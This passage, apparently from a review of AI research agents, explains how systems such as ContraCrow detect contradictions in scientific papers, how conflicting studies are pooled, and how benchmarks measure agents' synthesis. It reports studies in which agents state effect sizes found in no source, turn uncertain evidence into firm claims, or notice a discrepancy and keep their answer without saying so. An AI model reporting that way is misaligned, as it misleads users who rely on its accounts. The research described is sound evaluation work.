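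Earlier software mostly compared pairs of statements, as in Sosa's *Detecting Contradictory COVID-19 Drug Efficacy Claims from Biomedical Literature* (2023). In 2024, the non-profit FutureHouse introduced ContraCrow, which searches the literature for anything that contradicts a given paper. *Language Agents Achieve Superhuman Synthesis of Scientific Knowledge* (Skarlinski, Cox and colleagues, 2024) describes the system and compares its judgements with those of experts. Most later systems still break papers into single claims and compare those.

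### How ContraCrow works

ContraCrow runs on PaperQA2, FutureHouse's agent for answering questions from scientific papers. It checks a paper in five steps:

1. It extracts the claims. A language model reads the paper in short pieces and lists what each one asserts. A second model scores every claim for quality and generality, and ContraCrow drops those that score below 8 out of 10. "Low oxygen slows the growth of human cartilage cells" would be a good claim. "The cells in group 1 grew faster" would not, because it means nothing outside the paper.
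2. It searches for related papers. For each claim, PaperQA2 writes a keyword search, looks at what comes back and can try again with different words. It can also follow citations from the most useful papers, both to older work they cite and to newer work that cites them.
3. It ranks and summarises passages. PaperQA2 cuts the papers into passages and picks out those closest in meaning to the claim. A language model then summarises what each one says about the claim and scores its relevance out of 10. Up to 15 passages go forward.
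4. It scores the claim. A language model reads the summaries and chooses a grade on an 11-point scale, where 0 means explicit agreement, 5 means a lack of evidence and 10 means explicit contradiction.
5. It applies a threshold. ContraCrow flags any claim that scores 8 or more. Possible contradictions (6) and nuanced ones (7) don't count.

PaperQA2 searches the literature well. On 248 multiple-choice questions about details buried in recent biology papers, it answered 66.0% correctly, compared with 67.7% for biologists who had internet access and about a week to work. It was also better at declining questions it was likely to get wrong. Of the questions they answered, PaperQA2 got 85.2% right and the biologists got 73.8%.

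None of the five steps evaluates the quality of the contradicting paper. Step 3 ranks passages by relevance, so a careless experiment can count against a claim as strongly as a careful one. ContraCrow finds disagreements and leaves the user to decide which side is right.

### Results on a balanced test

To test ContraCrow, Skarlinski and colleagues created ContraDetect by turning the multiple-choice questions into statements. Half the statements are true, and the rest are made false by using one of the wrong answers. In their example, a question about the colour of grass becomes either "grass is green" or "grass is purple". ContraCrow should flag the false statements, because the paper behind each question contradicts them.

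ContraCrow's area under the ROC curve was 0.842. The curve plots the share of false statements that the system flags against the share of correct ones it flags, at each possible threshold. The area under it is the probability that a randomly chosen false statement gets a higher score than a randomly chosen correct one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect system gives 1.

This measure describes how well the scores separate the two groups. ContraCrow uses a threshold of 8, at which its accuracy was 73% and its precision, the share of flags that were right, was 88%. Its false-positive rate, the share of correct statements that it wrongly flagged, was 7%.

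Because half the statements were false and half were correct, ContraCrow's 73% accuracy is the average of the share of false statements it flagged and the share of correct statements it left alone. It left 93% of the correct statements alone, so it must have flagged about 53% of the false ones. It missed nearly half the contradictions, although these were unusually hard to find because the team had written the questions about details that ideally appear in only one paper.

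### Applying the same rates to ordinary papers

Half the statements in the test were false, but other papers probably contradict far fewer of the claims in an ordinary paper. A flag multiplies the odds that a claim is contradicted by 0.53/0.07, or about 7.6. If the odds are low to begin with, most flags will still be wrong:

| Share of claims that other papers contradict | Flags per 1,000 claims | Share of flags that are right |
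|---|---|---|
| 50% | 300 | 88% |
| 20% | 162 | 65% |
| 10% | 116 | 46% |
| 5% | 93 | 28% |
| 1% | 75 | 7% |

For example, if 50 of 1,000 claims were contradicted (a base rate of 5%), ContraCrow would catch 26.5 of them and wrongly flag 66.5 of the other 950. It would flag 9.3% of all claims, and about 28% of those flags would be correct.

Skarlinski and colleagues ran the system on 93 randomly chosen biology papers. It extracted 3,180 claims and flagged 6.85% of them as contradictory, an average of 2.34 per paper. Experts reviewed 100 of the flagged claims and agreed with the system on 70.

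ContraCrow also flagged a surprisingly small share of claims, smaller than in any row of the table. A false-positive rate of 7% would have produced more flags than ContraCrow raised even if no other paper had contradicted any claim, so the rate must have been lower on these papers than on the test. If 70% of the flags were correct, as the experts judged, and ContraCrow still caught 53% of contradictions, then other papers contradicted about 9% of the claims and the false-positive rate was about 2.3%.

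Chance could account for some of this difference. The test had at most 124 correct statements, so the 7% represents fewer than ten mistakes.

Another difference is that every correct statement in the test had a paper that supported it, while many claims in an ordinary paper concern something nobody else has examined. ContraCrow handles those claims well. Skarlinski and colleagues wrote 42 statements about things that, as far as they could tell, nobody had reported on, and ContraCrow answered "lack of evidence" 98% of the time.

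Suppose that, out of 1,000 claims, other papers contradict 50 and support 250, and nobody has tested the remaining 700. If ContraCrow wrongly flags 7% of the supported claims and 2% of the untested ones, it raises about 58 flags, of which about 46% are correct. If contradictions are also easier to find in ordinary papers than in the test, and ContraCrow catches 90% of them, 59% of its flags are correct. These proportions are invented, but they show that a different mix of claims could explain much of the gap.

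A similar study of Wikipedia shows roughly what to expect when contradictions are rare. *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues, 2025) introduced CLAIRE, an agent that looks for statements in one article that conflict with another article. CLAIRE flagged 44 of 700 randomly chosen facts (6.3%), close to ContraCrow's rate, and people confirmed 23 of the 44 (52%). At least 3.3% of the facts therefore contradicted something else in Wikipedia, and the true share is probably higher because CLAIRE misses some contradictions.

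### Did the system sway the experts?

The experts who upheld 70% of ContraCrow's flags had read its reasoning first. They also saw only the passages it had cited, so they would not have known about any others that supported the claim. Both could have made them more likely to agree with the flags.

The Skarlinski team shared the first concern and ran a blind test. Five experts judged 30 claims, 20 of which ContraCrow had flagged, and at least two experts judged each claim. They read all the passages that ContraCrow had considered, but not its reasoning, and decided whether the claim was contradicted. On average, the experts agreed with one another on 75.5% of claims and with ContraCrow on 60.4%.

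The experts agreed with ContraCrow on 60.4% of claims, or about 18 of the 30. If they accepted nine of the ten claims that ContraCrow had not flagged, they upheld only about nine of its 20 flags. To have upheld 70% of the flags, they would have had to find contradictions in about six of the ten unflagged claims, which seems unlikely. This estimate is approximate because each expert judged only some of the claims, but it suggests that the 70% figure is too high.

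The blind test was also harder for the experts. They had to read up to 15 passages per claim and could have overlooked contradictions that ContraCrow had found. One expert, who had worked on many other benchmarks, said without being asked that this was the hardest task yet. Because the experts disagreed with one another about a quarter of the time, no system could have agreed with all of them.

Skarlinski and colleagues suspect that the main problem was overconfidence, with ContraCrow giving claims more extreme scores than the experts did. The first expert review also suggests that its scores are a weak measure of certainty. Experts upheld 70% of the claims scored 8 and 70% of those scored 9 or 10, so a user would have gained nothing by checking only the highest scores.

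The paper multiplies 2.34 flags by 70% to get 1.64 contradictions per paper, and calls this a lower bound. That is reasonable if the experts were right, since ContraCrow misses many contradictions. If ContraCrow's reasoning swayed the experts, the true number could be lower. The reported F1 score of 0.82 is even less informative. F1 combines precision with recall, the share of real contradictions that a system catches. The experts reviewed only claims that had already been flagged, so recall was automatically 100%. With a precision of 70%, that gives an F1 of 0.82 regardless of what the system missed elsewhere.

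A tool with these error rates can still save a lot of work. A reader who checks ContraCrow's flags looks into two or three claims per paper instead of about 34, with the relevant passages already at hand. Eight experienced Wikipedia editors found 64.7% more inconsistencies per hour with CLAIRE than with their usual tools, which could include search engines and chatbots.

### A real conflict and an outdated claim

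A correctly flagged contradiction can mean very different things. ContraCrow flagged one about LEF1, a protein found in some colorectal tumours. In 2010, Kriegl and colleagues reported that patients whose tumours had more LEF1 tended to live longer. In 2011, Lin and colleagues reported that patients with high levels tended to die sooner, and linked the protein to the spread of cancer to the liver. Both teams used tissue microarrays, which are slides that hold small samples from many tumours, so the broad type of method doesn't explain the difference. Other studies have since supported Lin and colleagues' result.

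A doctor who read only the 2010 paper might take a high LEF1 level as good news. Flagging the contradiction is useful even before anyone has worked out which result is right, because it stops the reader from relying on either one alone.

ContraCrow also flagged the claim that a guanylate-binding protein (GBP), which human cells make in response to an immune signal, is found only in the cytosol, the fluid inside a cell. The claim came from a 1985 paper on fibroblasts, a common type of connective tissue cell. Later research found proteins of this family in several other compartments and on membranes. ContraCrow was right to flag the word "only", but the conflict came from what biologists had learned since 1985 rather than from a dispute, and the original measurement may have been good.

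An agent that reported both outdated claims and open questions as "contradicted" would make the GBP literature look less settled than it is. Publication dates help to tell the two apart. If only old papers support a claim and newer ones consistently contradict it, the claim is probably outdated. If recent papers still disagree with each other, the question is probably open. Dates alone can mislead, though, because the newest paper may be wrong.

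### Finding the other side

ContraCrow's score reflects both finding the contradicting paper and recognising that it contradicts the claim. If a search finds 70% of the contradicting evidence and the model correctly identifies 80% of that evidence, the system catches only 56% overall, and a better language model can't recover what the search missed.

Contradictions are hard to search for because many search tools match text by meaning, and they can treat "the gel reduced pain" and "the gel did not reduce pain" as almost the same. Sahoo, Sasidharan and colleagues (2026), in *Negation is Not Semantic*, built a system for a 2025 research contest that required medical answers to include contradicting evidence. Keyword search gave them a better balance, scoring 0.81 for finding supporting evidence and 0.75 for finding contradictions. The contest had no answer key they could use during development,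 so they measured these scores on a substitute set of scientific claims.

Other groups extract claims in advance, so that an agent doesn't have to start from whole papers each time. *Large Knowledge Model* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes an index of about 1.4 billion claims, linked to the evidence and reasoning behind them. In a test with 50 papers per claim, the index retrieved 67.8% of the known contradicting evidence, compared with 47.4% for the search results supplied with the test. However, it found at least one known piece of evidence for 85% of the claims, compared with 90% for the supplied results.

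*AskChem* (2026) does something similar for chemistry, with 2.4 million claims and 171,342 links between them, including "supports" and "contradicts". Every claim comes with a source and an exact quotation, which makes mistakes easier to trace, but a claim may still misrepresent the quotation.

*Introducing PaperQA3* (White, Braza and colleagues, 2026) describes PaperQA2's direct successor, an agent that can read figures and tables as well as text. This matters because a conflicting result may appear only in a graph. General models can also read figures to some extent. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal*, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash spotted a contradiction that depended on an image of a laboratory gel. PaperQA3 also gives its language model information on whether a paper has been retracted or comes from a predatory journal, one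 that charges authors without proper review. This should stop some worthless papers from counting as contradictions. The announcement reports large gains over PaperQA2 at answering questions but no score for detecting contradictions, so it is unclear how much ContraCrow's results would improve with a current agent.

### Contradictions that depend on context

Many apparent contradictions disappear when someone reads the details. *Towards a characterization of apparent contradictions* attributes most of the conflicting claims it examined to differences in context, such as the species or the dose.

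Hossain, Jennifer and colleagues (2026), in *BioDivergence*, built a test that separates these cases from direct contradictions. In one version, a small language model labelled only seven of 2,500 pairs of claims as direct contradictions. That figure may be too low. When a different small model relabelled 1,000 pairs, it agreed with the first on only 64% and found direct contradictions considerably more often.

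In the same version, a program that always chose the most common label was right 71% of the time without finding any contradictions. Mistral-7B, a small model that could find some, was right only 59% of the time. More capable models would probably do much better, but with labels this uncertain, it would be hard to tell a model's mistakes from errors in the labels.

The most recent successor, DrugCon, works on clinical trials. In *Detecting Contradictory Evidence on Drug-Disease Associations at Scale*, Lan, Menke and colleagues (2026) applied it to 224,756 trial abstracts. DrugCon extracts each trial's conclusion, groups conclusions about the same drug and disease, and looks for contradictions within each group. Grouping avoids many pointless comparisons, but the method works only where studies ask similar questions.

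Lan and colleagues tested DrugCon on 542 contradictory pairs of claims. The trials measured different outcomes in 64% of the pairs and studied different populations in 51%. About three-quarters of the pairs had more than one such difference. DrugCon had an F1 score of 0.744 for detecting contradictions, but only 0.482 for identifying the differences that might explain them.

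## Reconciling contradictory findings

When two papers conflict, an agent still has to tell the user what to believe. It can weigh the studies by their precision and quality, look for a condition that explains the difference, decide that newer work has replaced older work, or suspend judgement. The right choice depends on why the papers disagree.

### Four ways to resolve a conflict

It makes sense to weigh conflicting studies against each other when they address the same question under similar conditions and disagree because of chance or because some teams worked less carefully. An example would be six trials of one stretching programme in similar patients. A study deserves more weight if it measured the effect precisely and its design protected it against bias, and counting the papers on each side ignores both factors.

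Sometimes both papers are right, and a difference in conditions explains the conflict. In the cartilage example, low oxygen may help fresh cells and do nothing for cells that have divided many times. But any two laboratories differ in dozens of ways, so an agent can nearly always find a difference afterwards and present it as the cause. An explanation is much stronger if someone proposed it before seeing the results, or if one laboratory changed only the condition in question and saw the effect appear and disappear. Without such support, the agent should present the explanation as a guess to test.

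Newer work supersedes older work when it fixes a specific fault. The fruit fly immunity experiments that used purified components replaced the earlier ones because they removed the contaminant, which explained the earlier teams' results. A later date alone is not enough, so a small, careless experiment from this year shouldn't outweigh a large, careful one from 2015.

Suspending judgement is right when the evidence fits several answers about equally well. It differs from concluding that a treatment has no effect. If a trial with 20 patients finds no significant difference, the treatment may be useless or may help a great deal. The agent should then fit its answer to the user. The cartilage laboratory can test both oxygen levels in a few weeks, but a doctor may have to choose a treatment today and needs to know which option the evidence slightly favours. An agent that always answers "uncertain"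 avoids false claims but doesn't help either of them decide what to do.

### Pooling two results

The usual way to weigh studies by precision is inverse-variance pooling. Each study needs an estimate of the effect and a standard error, which measures how far chance alone is likely to push the estimate from the truth. A study's weight is 1 divided by its squared standard error, so halving the standard error quadruples the weight. The pooled effect is the weighted average:

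pooled effect = sum of (weight × effect) / sum of weights

Its standard error is 1 divided by the square root of the summed weights.

Suppose two laboratories measure how much low oxygen improves the health of cartilage cells, on a scale where zero means no benefit.

| | Effect | Standard error | Weight | Weight × effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory A | 0.8 | 0.4 | 6.25 | 5 |
| Laboratory B | 0.1 | 0.1 | 100 | 10 |
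| Total | | | 106.25 | 15 |

The pooled effect is 15/106.25, or 0.14, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.33. Laboratory A's result is barely significant and laboratory B's isn't, so an agent that counted votes might conclude that the evidence is evenly split. Pooling gives laboratory B 94% of the weight and suggests that any benefit is small.

Counting votes can also hide a real effect. If two studies each find an effect of 0.2 with a standard error of 0.12, neither is significant, so both count as votes against the effect. Pooling them gives an estimate of 0.2 with a standard error of 0.085, which is significant.

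The formula assumes each standard error is correct. If laboratory B treated thirty dishes from one donor as thirty donors, its true standard error might be 0.4. With that value, the two laboratories would get equal weight and the pooled effect would rise to 0.45. A precise estimate can also be biased, so reviewers usually handle bias separately, by repeating the analysis without the weakest studies or by lowering the GRADE rating.

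### When the average describes neither laboratory

Before trusting a pooled effect, an agent should check for heterogeneity, meaning variation between studies beyond what chance would produce. A common measure, Q, takes each study's distance from the pooled effect, squares it, multiplies it by the study's weight and adds up the results. Here that gives

Q = 6.25 × (0.8 − 0.14)² + 100 × (0.1 − 0.14)² = 2.88.

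If the two studies differed only by chance, Q would average 1, one less than the number of studies. I-squared expresses the excess as a percentage of Q: (2.88 − 1)/2.88 = 65%. This means that roughly 65% of the variation reflects real differences between the studies. But an estimate from only two studies is imprecise, and chance alone would produce a Q at least this large about 9% of the time.

Suppose laboratory A used fresh cells, laboratory B used old ones, and both measured correctly. The benefit is 0.8 for fresh cells and 0.1 for old cells, so a pooled effect of 0.14 is far too low for fresh cells. It is close to 0.1 only because laboratory B's experiment was more precise. If the standard errors were swapped, the pooled effect would be 0.76, even though the biology would be the same. The agent should report the two results separately.

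Reviewers often use a random-effects model, which assumes that the true effect varies from study to study and estimates the average. Here, the standard version weights the studies more evenly and gives 0.34, with an interval from −0.31 to 1.00. The wide interval reflects the disagreement more fairly, but the laboratory still can't tell from it which cells benefit. *Learning study similarity to investigate heterogeneity in meta-analysis* (2026) proposes using language models to group similar studies and pooling the results within each group. That could separate the fresh cells from the old ones if the papers report the cells' age.

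High heterogeneity doesn't always prevent a useful conclusion. *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* (Polzak, Lozano and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a Cochrane analysis of two large cholera vaccine trials. One found 76% fewer cases over two years and the other 45% fewer, with an I-squared of 95%. The vaccine worked in both trials, though the size of the effect differed.

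### MedEvidence

Polzak's team built MedEvidence to test whether language models reach the same conclusions as systematic reviewers when they read the same studies. It has 284 questions from 100 Cochrane reviews. For each question, the model compares an outcome, such as pain or deaths, between two treatments and must answer "higher", "lower", "no difference", "uncertain effect" or "insufficient data". The team gave the models the studies that the reviewers used, so a poor search can't explain a wrong answer. They provided the full text of 114 of the 329 articles and the abstracts of the rest.

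Of the 24 models the team tested, DeepSeek V3 scored highest at 62.4% and GPT-4.1 scored 60.4%, each with a margin of error of about six points. Models with extra medical training did no better than the general models they were built from. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are out of date, but the mistakes are still worth knowing about.

DeepSeek V3 was right 92% of the time when every source agreed with the reviewers and 41% of the time when none did. Part of this gap comes from how Polzak and colleagues defined agreement. They had DeepSeek V3 answer each question from one study at a time, and counted the study as agreeing if the answer matched the reviewers'. When a question had only one study, "agreement" therefore meant almost the same thing as the model answering correctly. A study that the model misread also counted as disagreeing. The gap is still consistent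 with the model's answers, which mostly repeated what the papers said.

One question that every model got wrong concerned a trial that gave people with Parkinson's disease either methylphenidate, a stimulant, or a placebo. Fatigue fell significantly in the drug group but not in the placebo group, and DeepSeek V3 concluded that the drug reduced fatigue. The reviewers compared the two groups' improvements directly and found no difference. Both results are possible if, for example, fatigue fell by six points with the drug and four with the placebo, each with a standard error of 2.8. Only the drug group's fall would be significant, and the two-point difference between the groups, with a standard error of about four, would not be.

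This question involved only one study, and no model reached 60% on single-study questions. Much of the difficulty in MedEvidence therefore comes from judging individual papers rather than reconciling conflicts between them.

Another question that every model got wrong did involve two trials with conflicting results on whether a drain after surgery prevents pockets of fluid from forming. DeepSeek V3 described the conflict accurately and answered "uncertain effect". The reviewers pooled the trials and found no significant difference. Polzak and colleagues saw no sign that the model had tried to pool them.

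The more common problem was that models chose "uncertain effect" too rarely and tended to confuse it with "no difference". DeepSeek V3 was the only model to correctly answer one such question, about a trial of 87 premature babies that found two cases of a serious bowel disease in one group and none in the other. It correctly identified the numbers as too small to support a conclusion.

Polzak and colleagues also told the models to summarise each study's design and population and grade its evidence before answering. Accuracy still depended heavily on how certain the evidence was. The five weakest models improved, but DeepSeek V3's performance dropped by nearly 20%. These results don't rule out a benefit from grading evidence, because the models answered from their own summaries, which may have left out important numbers, and the grading table mostly ranked types of study, which does little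 to distinguish between randomised trials.

### CochraneForest

In many MedEvidence questions the studies agree, whereas the CochraneForest dataset includes only cases in which at least two studies reached different conclusions. In *Query-driven Document-level Scientific Evidence Extraction from Biomedical Studies*, Pronesti, Bettencourt-Silva and colleagues (2025) built the dataset from 202 forest plots in 48 Cochrane reviews and supplied the full text of all 263 studies. A forest plot charts each study's estimate and confidence interval, usually with the pooled result underneath.

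These conflicts are often milder than they sound, because a study that favours a treatment is counted as contradicting one that finds no significant difference. Two studies could both find an effect of 0.2, one with a standard error of 0.09 and the other with 0.12, and count as a conflict because only the first result is significant at the 5% level, even though their estimates are identical.

CochraneForest also doesn't test reconciliation, because the model only has to state what each study concluded about the question, not give an overall answer. The best system, built on a 2024 Mistral model, reached an F1 score of 67.3%, compared with 46.1% for the same model without the papers.

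Models did better when they extracted numbers instead of looking for a conclusion in the text. In *Enhancing Study-Level Inference from Clinical Trial Papers via Reinforcement Learning-Based Numeric Reasoning*, Pronesti, Lorandi and colleagues (2025) had models find the group sizes and results, then used fixed formulas to calculate the effect and its confidence interval. This raised F1 to about 80% on a slightly different version of CochraneForest, even for a small model they had trained for the task. By contrast, when they gave four models only the relevant passages for 30 questions, none exceeded 68%.

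Ordinary software can then pool the results. *AutoForest* (Pronesti, Miculescu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that extracts the data with Claude Sonnet 4.5, pools the results and reports I-squared. In a test with 32 forest plots, it extracted over 80% of the data correctly, while four clinical experts working by hand extracted 46% correctly. The experts' score is surprisingly low for work that reviewers do routinely, so the test conditions may have held them back. When the experts corrected AutoForest's output, accuracy rose to 90%, and the average time per task fell from 70 minutes to 30.

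The user chooses which studies to upload, and AutoForest proposes a treatment, comparison and outcome that they all share. It doesn't match the studies on their patients, so the user would have to notice if one trial enrolled teenagers and another enrolled people in their seventies. The same approach would pool the fresh cartilage cells with the old ones. Software has made the arithmetic easy, so the agent's judgement matters most in deciding whether the studies should be pooled at all.

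### Results from 2026

*Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (Jung, Diniz and colleagues, 2026) reports the most recent results. In its test, SciConBench, agents search the web and write a paragraph that answers the question of a Cochrane review, while filters block the review. A language model then splits the paragraph into single facts and checks them against the review. Precision is the share of the agent's facts that the review supports, with a penalty for contradictions, and recall is the share of the reviewers' conclusions that the agent covers.

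These are four of the seven models in the September 2026 results, which cover 185 recent reviews:

| Model | F1 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.48 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.37 |

The reviewers' own conclusions scored 0.95 in an earlier round. The checker is given only the review's abstract and plain-language summary, so it may count a correct detail from one of the trials as unsupported. GPT-6.1 Sol's F1 of 0.41 therefore doesn't mean that most of what it wrote was false. For o3-deep-research, the best agent in the first round, the review supported 45% of the facts in its answers, contradicted 6% and didn't mention the rest. Still, 73% of its answers contained at least one contradicted fact.

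Jung and colleagues also read 20 logs to see where agents went wrong, and found synthesis failures in 18 and search or source selection failures in six. Agents turned "very uncertain" evidence into claims that a treatment worked, sometimes after finding the review that contradicted them, and reported precise effect sizes that appeared in none of their sources. Some read older studies instead of newer, better ones. Twenty logs are too few to estimate how common each mistake is, but overstating certainty was also a problem in MedEvidence, which did not involve search.

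In a test that supplied the abstracts, models also relied too readily on what they read. *MedMeta* (Ha, Favre and Portet, 2026) tested how well models from 2025 could write the conclusions of 81 meta-analyses, which statistically pool the results of earlier studies. The best average score was 3.17 out of 5. When the researchers reversed the findings in every abstract, all the models scored about 1 because they faithfully summarised the false evidence.

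Ha and colleagues treat this as a failure to reject misinformation. The test is harsh because the reversed abstracts agreed with one another and conflicted only with what a model might have learned in training. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 2.90 without any abstracts, so its training did provide some useful information. But an agent that rejected every paper that contradicted its training would miss real discoveries. It would do better to report what the papers found and warn the user that this contradicts earlier knowledge.

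### Is a review panel a fair standard?

MedEvidence and SciConBench treat a review's conclusion as the correct answer, but a review gives one panel's interpretation of the studies available at the time. One MedEvidence question concerns a device that closes a small hole in the heart to prevent strokes. A 2015 review found no difference between the device and drug treatment. None of its three trials had found a significant benefit in the main analysis, though one had in secondary analyses. DeepSeek V3 noted this, answered "uncertain effect" and was marked wrong. Longer follow-up of the trial with the positive secondary analyses, published in 2017, found significantly fewer strokes with the device.

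The reviewers had good reason to rely on the main analysis, because secondary analyses are easier to distort. Even so, "uncertain" was arguably the better answer.

Test questions can also leave out the uncertainty in a review's conclusions. In MedEvidence, a statement that a treatment "may reduce" an outcome became the answer "lower", so a model could lose a point for answering that the evidence is uncertain, even though the reviewers had doubts about it too.

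Findings can also appear to conflict because they differ in scope. In an example from Jung and colleagues, o3-deep-research wrote that early open surgery for one type of brain haemorrhage had not significantly improved survival or recovery. Jung and colleagues count this answer as reversing the effect, because the review concluded that surgery to remove the clot may improve both. But the agent was writing about one kind of surgery and the review about clot removal surgery in general, so both statements could be true.

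Two doctors who checked whether reviews supported or contradicted the agents' statements agreed 69% of the time, and a third doctor settled the rest. The reviewers' own conclusions scored 0.95, which shows that the scoring works, but a second, independent panel would probably score lower, and nobody has measured by how much.

A model can also match a review's conclusions by remembering them. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Evidence-Based Clinical Question Answering* (2025) tested GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 and found that the odds of a correct answer rose by about 30% with each doubling of a review's citations. Questions about highly cited reviews may be easier, but models have probably also seen more about those reviews in training. SciConBench reduces this problem by using recent reviews.

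Agreement with a panel is still a reasonable test of whether an agent can apply standard review methods, and it catches errors such as the one about methylphenidate. To test whether an agent reaches the truth, researchers could give it only the early studies on a question and score its answer against a much larger trial that came later.

### From clinical trials to the laboratory

Clinical trials are an imperfect stand-in for laboratory biology, partly because their results are easier to pool. A trial report normally gives the group sizes and enough statistics to calculate a standard error, but in the cancer replication project, the original papers reported a statistical analysis for fewer than half of the experiments. Laboratories also measure different things. If one team counts living cells and another measures the activity of a gene, there may be no common scale for averaging their results.

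Conditions also vary more in the laboratory than in medicine, and even the Brazilian teams that repeated the same experiments got noticeably different results. Weighting findings by precision will therefore be right less often, and an agent will more often need to find a condition that explains the conflict or suspend judgement.

An agent can't earn credit on MedEvidence for finding such a condition, because "it depends" isn't one of the five answers. In a question about antibiotics before breast surgery, DeepSeek V3's response included the possibility that the benefit might depend on the type of operation, but the model still had to choose one answer for all of them. The scores therefore reveal little about this skill, which is probably the one laboratory biologists would need most. Formal reviews of laboratory work are also rarer, so a similar test with accepted answers would be hard to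 write.

Social scientists have begun to work on explaining conflicting findings. *Building an Atlas of Social Experiments* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes ExAtlas, which predicts an experiment's result from a weighted combination of similar earlier ones. It makes no prediction if no combination is close enough to the new experiment, which was the case for about 80% of the management and psychology experiments in the main test. It predicted the direction correctly for all 59 of the others. When an actual result goes in the opposite direction from the prediction, a language model proposes a condition that might explain why. Experts found one of these explanations plausible and hadn't thought of it themselves, but it would take an experiment to show whether it is correct.

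Laboratory biologists can often run that experiment in weeks, whereas a new clinical trial may take years. For the cartilage conflict, an agent could propose taking cells from several donors, growing some until they have divided many times, and testing fresh and old cells at both oxygen levels. If low oxygen helps only the fresh cells, the age of the cells explains the disagreement. If it helps neither, laboratory A's result was probably a fluke or depended on something else about its cells. If it helps both, laboratory B probably missed a real benefit, and the agent should recheck how that laboratory measured cell health.

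## Errors of judgement in long investigations

In MedEvidence and similar tests, a model answers one question about a few sources it is given. An agent on a long investigation may read hundreds of pages. It has to notice doubtful sources without being prompted, and still remember those doubts when it writes its report.

Suppose an agent working for the cartilage laboratory notes early on that low oxygen kept the cells in one paper healthy, but that all the cells came from one donor. When its notes later grow too long for the model to handle, the agent condenses this one to "low oxygen keeps cartilage cells healthy". It then searches for the best oxygen level, taking the benefit for granted, and recommends a low-oxygen incubator in its report. If someone had shown it the original paper and asked whether one donor was enough, it would probably have said no.

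### How a doubtful finding becomes a premise

AI models tend to drop caveats when they summarise. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025) compared AI and human summaries of the same 100 medical articles. The odds of a generalised conclusion were almost five times as high in summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek as in those written by people. A generalised conclusion might be that a drug reduces pain, when the study found only that it reduced pain in the participants.

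Agents often have access only to a paper's abstract, which can leave out important caveats. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) found that in some fields, a model interpreted the main result as stronger when given the abstract than when given the discussion. The study used one model and a small set of journals from one publisher.

Small losses add up when an agent rewrites its notes several times. If each rewrite had a hypothetical 90% chance of keeping a caveat, the caveat would have a 59% chance of surviving five rewrites. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, warns that a hedged finding can lose its hedge when an agent merges its stored notes.

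Facts can disappear too, but that may do less harm. In *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026), researchers had Claude compress 2,000 pharmacology facts into a summary about one thirty-seventh as long, then tested it on 20 of them. Claude answered eight correctly and said it no longer had the other 12. A model is less likely to notice a missing caveat, because the sentence looks complete without it.

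Combining sources seems riskier than summarising them one at a time. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, traced sentences on general topics through three open-source research systems, in which some models search and take notes and another writes the report. In Nvidia's AI-Q, 62% of the sentences that summarised a whole set of search results were unsupported or badly cited, compared with 0.9% in MS-Agent, which summarised one document at a time. The systems used different models, which may explain some of the gap.

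It is less clear how often early mistakes distort later work. In *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026) followed six agents through 100 general questions chosen because they tend to provoke errors. The agents used much less of what they found late in the work, even when it was more relevant. In the Google and OpenAI agents, more than 57% of the errors that led to other errors arose in the first third of the work, but some of this is to be expected because early errors have more time to spread. Spreading was also rare, with only 0.2 to 1.8% of planned steps resting on an earlier false claim. In AI-Q, 85% of the errors in the final reports began with the model that wrote the report, although it made fewer mistakes per sentence than the note-taking models.

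An agent can also notice a problem and carry on. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) tested agents on biology data after removing the evidence for the correct answers. The Claude agents noticed the loss but still gave the original answers often enough to earn 77% of the benchmark's credit. Agents also often kept the original answer when the evidence was reversed. A biologist might reasonably distrust data that contradict well-established findings, but most of the agents that kept the original answer never mentioned a conflict.

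*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) gives an example from chemistry. An agent trying to identify a molecule worked out that its candidate should produce a signal from six hydrogen atoms, but the measured signal came from three. The agent noted the discrepancy and still gave the candidate as its final answer.

Agents also do not reliably go back to check. *Agon* (2026), which describes an automated research system, reports that its agents sometimes treated an encouraging summary as evidence without returning to the raw logs. In *Into the Unknown* (2026), an agent kept trusting its own checking program through several reviews without confirming that the program covered the whole plan, so the agent never ran some of the required experiments.

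### The order of the evidence

The order in which a model reads two conflicting sources can change its answer, even when both are in its context. The evidence comes from *HealthContradict* (2025), a set of yes-or-no health questions, each with one web page that supports the correct answer and one that contradicts it. The original study tested small models. *When Evidence Conflicts* (Han, Lan and Kilicoglu, 2026) used all 920 questions to test six newer open-weight models, which are also small by current standards.

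| What the models read | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|
| No page | 82.4% |
| Correct page only | 91.6% |
| Incorrect page only | 42.5% |
| Correct page, then incorrect page | 82.5% |
| Incorrect page, then correct page | 71.4% |

On average, reading both pages didn't help the models, even when the correct page came first, and putting the incorrect page first lowered scores by 11 points. All six models did worse with the incorrect page first, though the gap ranged from 19 points for Phi-4 to a statistically insignificant two points for Qwen3.5-9B. Swapping the order of the pages changed between 11% and 25% of each model's answers.

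The models were often highly confident in wrong answers. For example, Qwen3-8B was asked whether exercise can lower cholesterol and was given two pages, one correctly recommending exercise to improve cholesterol levels and the other claiming that exercise doesn't directly lower cholesterol. It answered yes when the correct page came first and no when that page came second, with almost complete confidence both times.

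Han and colleagues then let the models abstain. Each model answered only the questions with the highest scores and declined the rest. Confidence alone was a poor score when the model had read only the incorrect page, because the answers it was surest of were slightly less accurate than the full set. The team therefore trained a detector to predict which answers would be confidently wrong, and combined its prediction with the model's confidence. These are the average gains in accuracy over using confidence alone, in percentage points:

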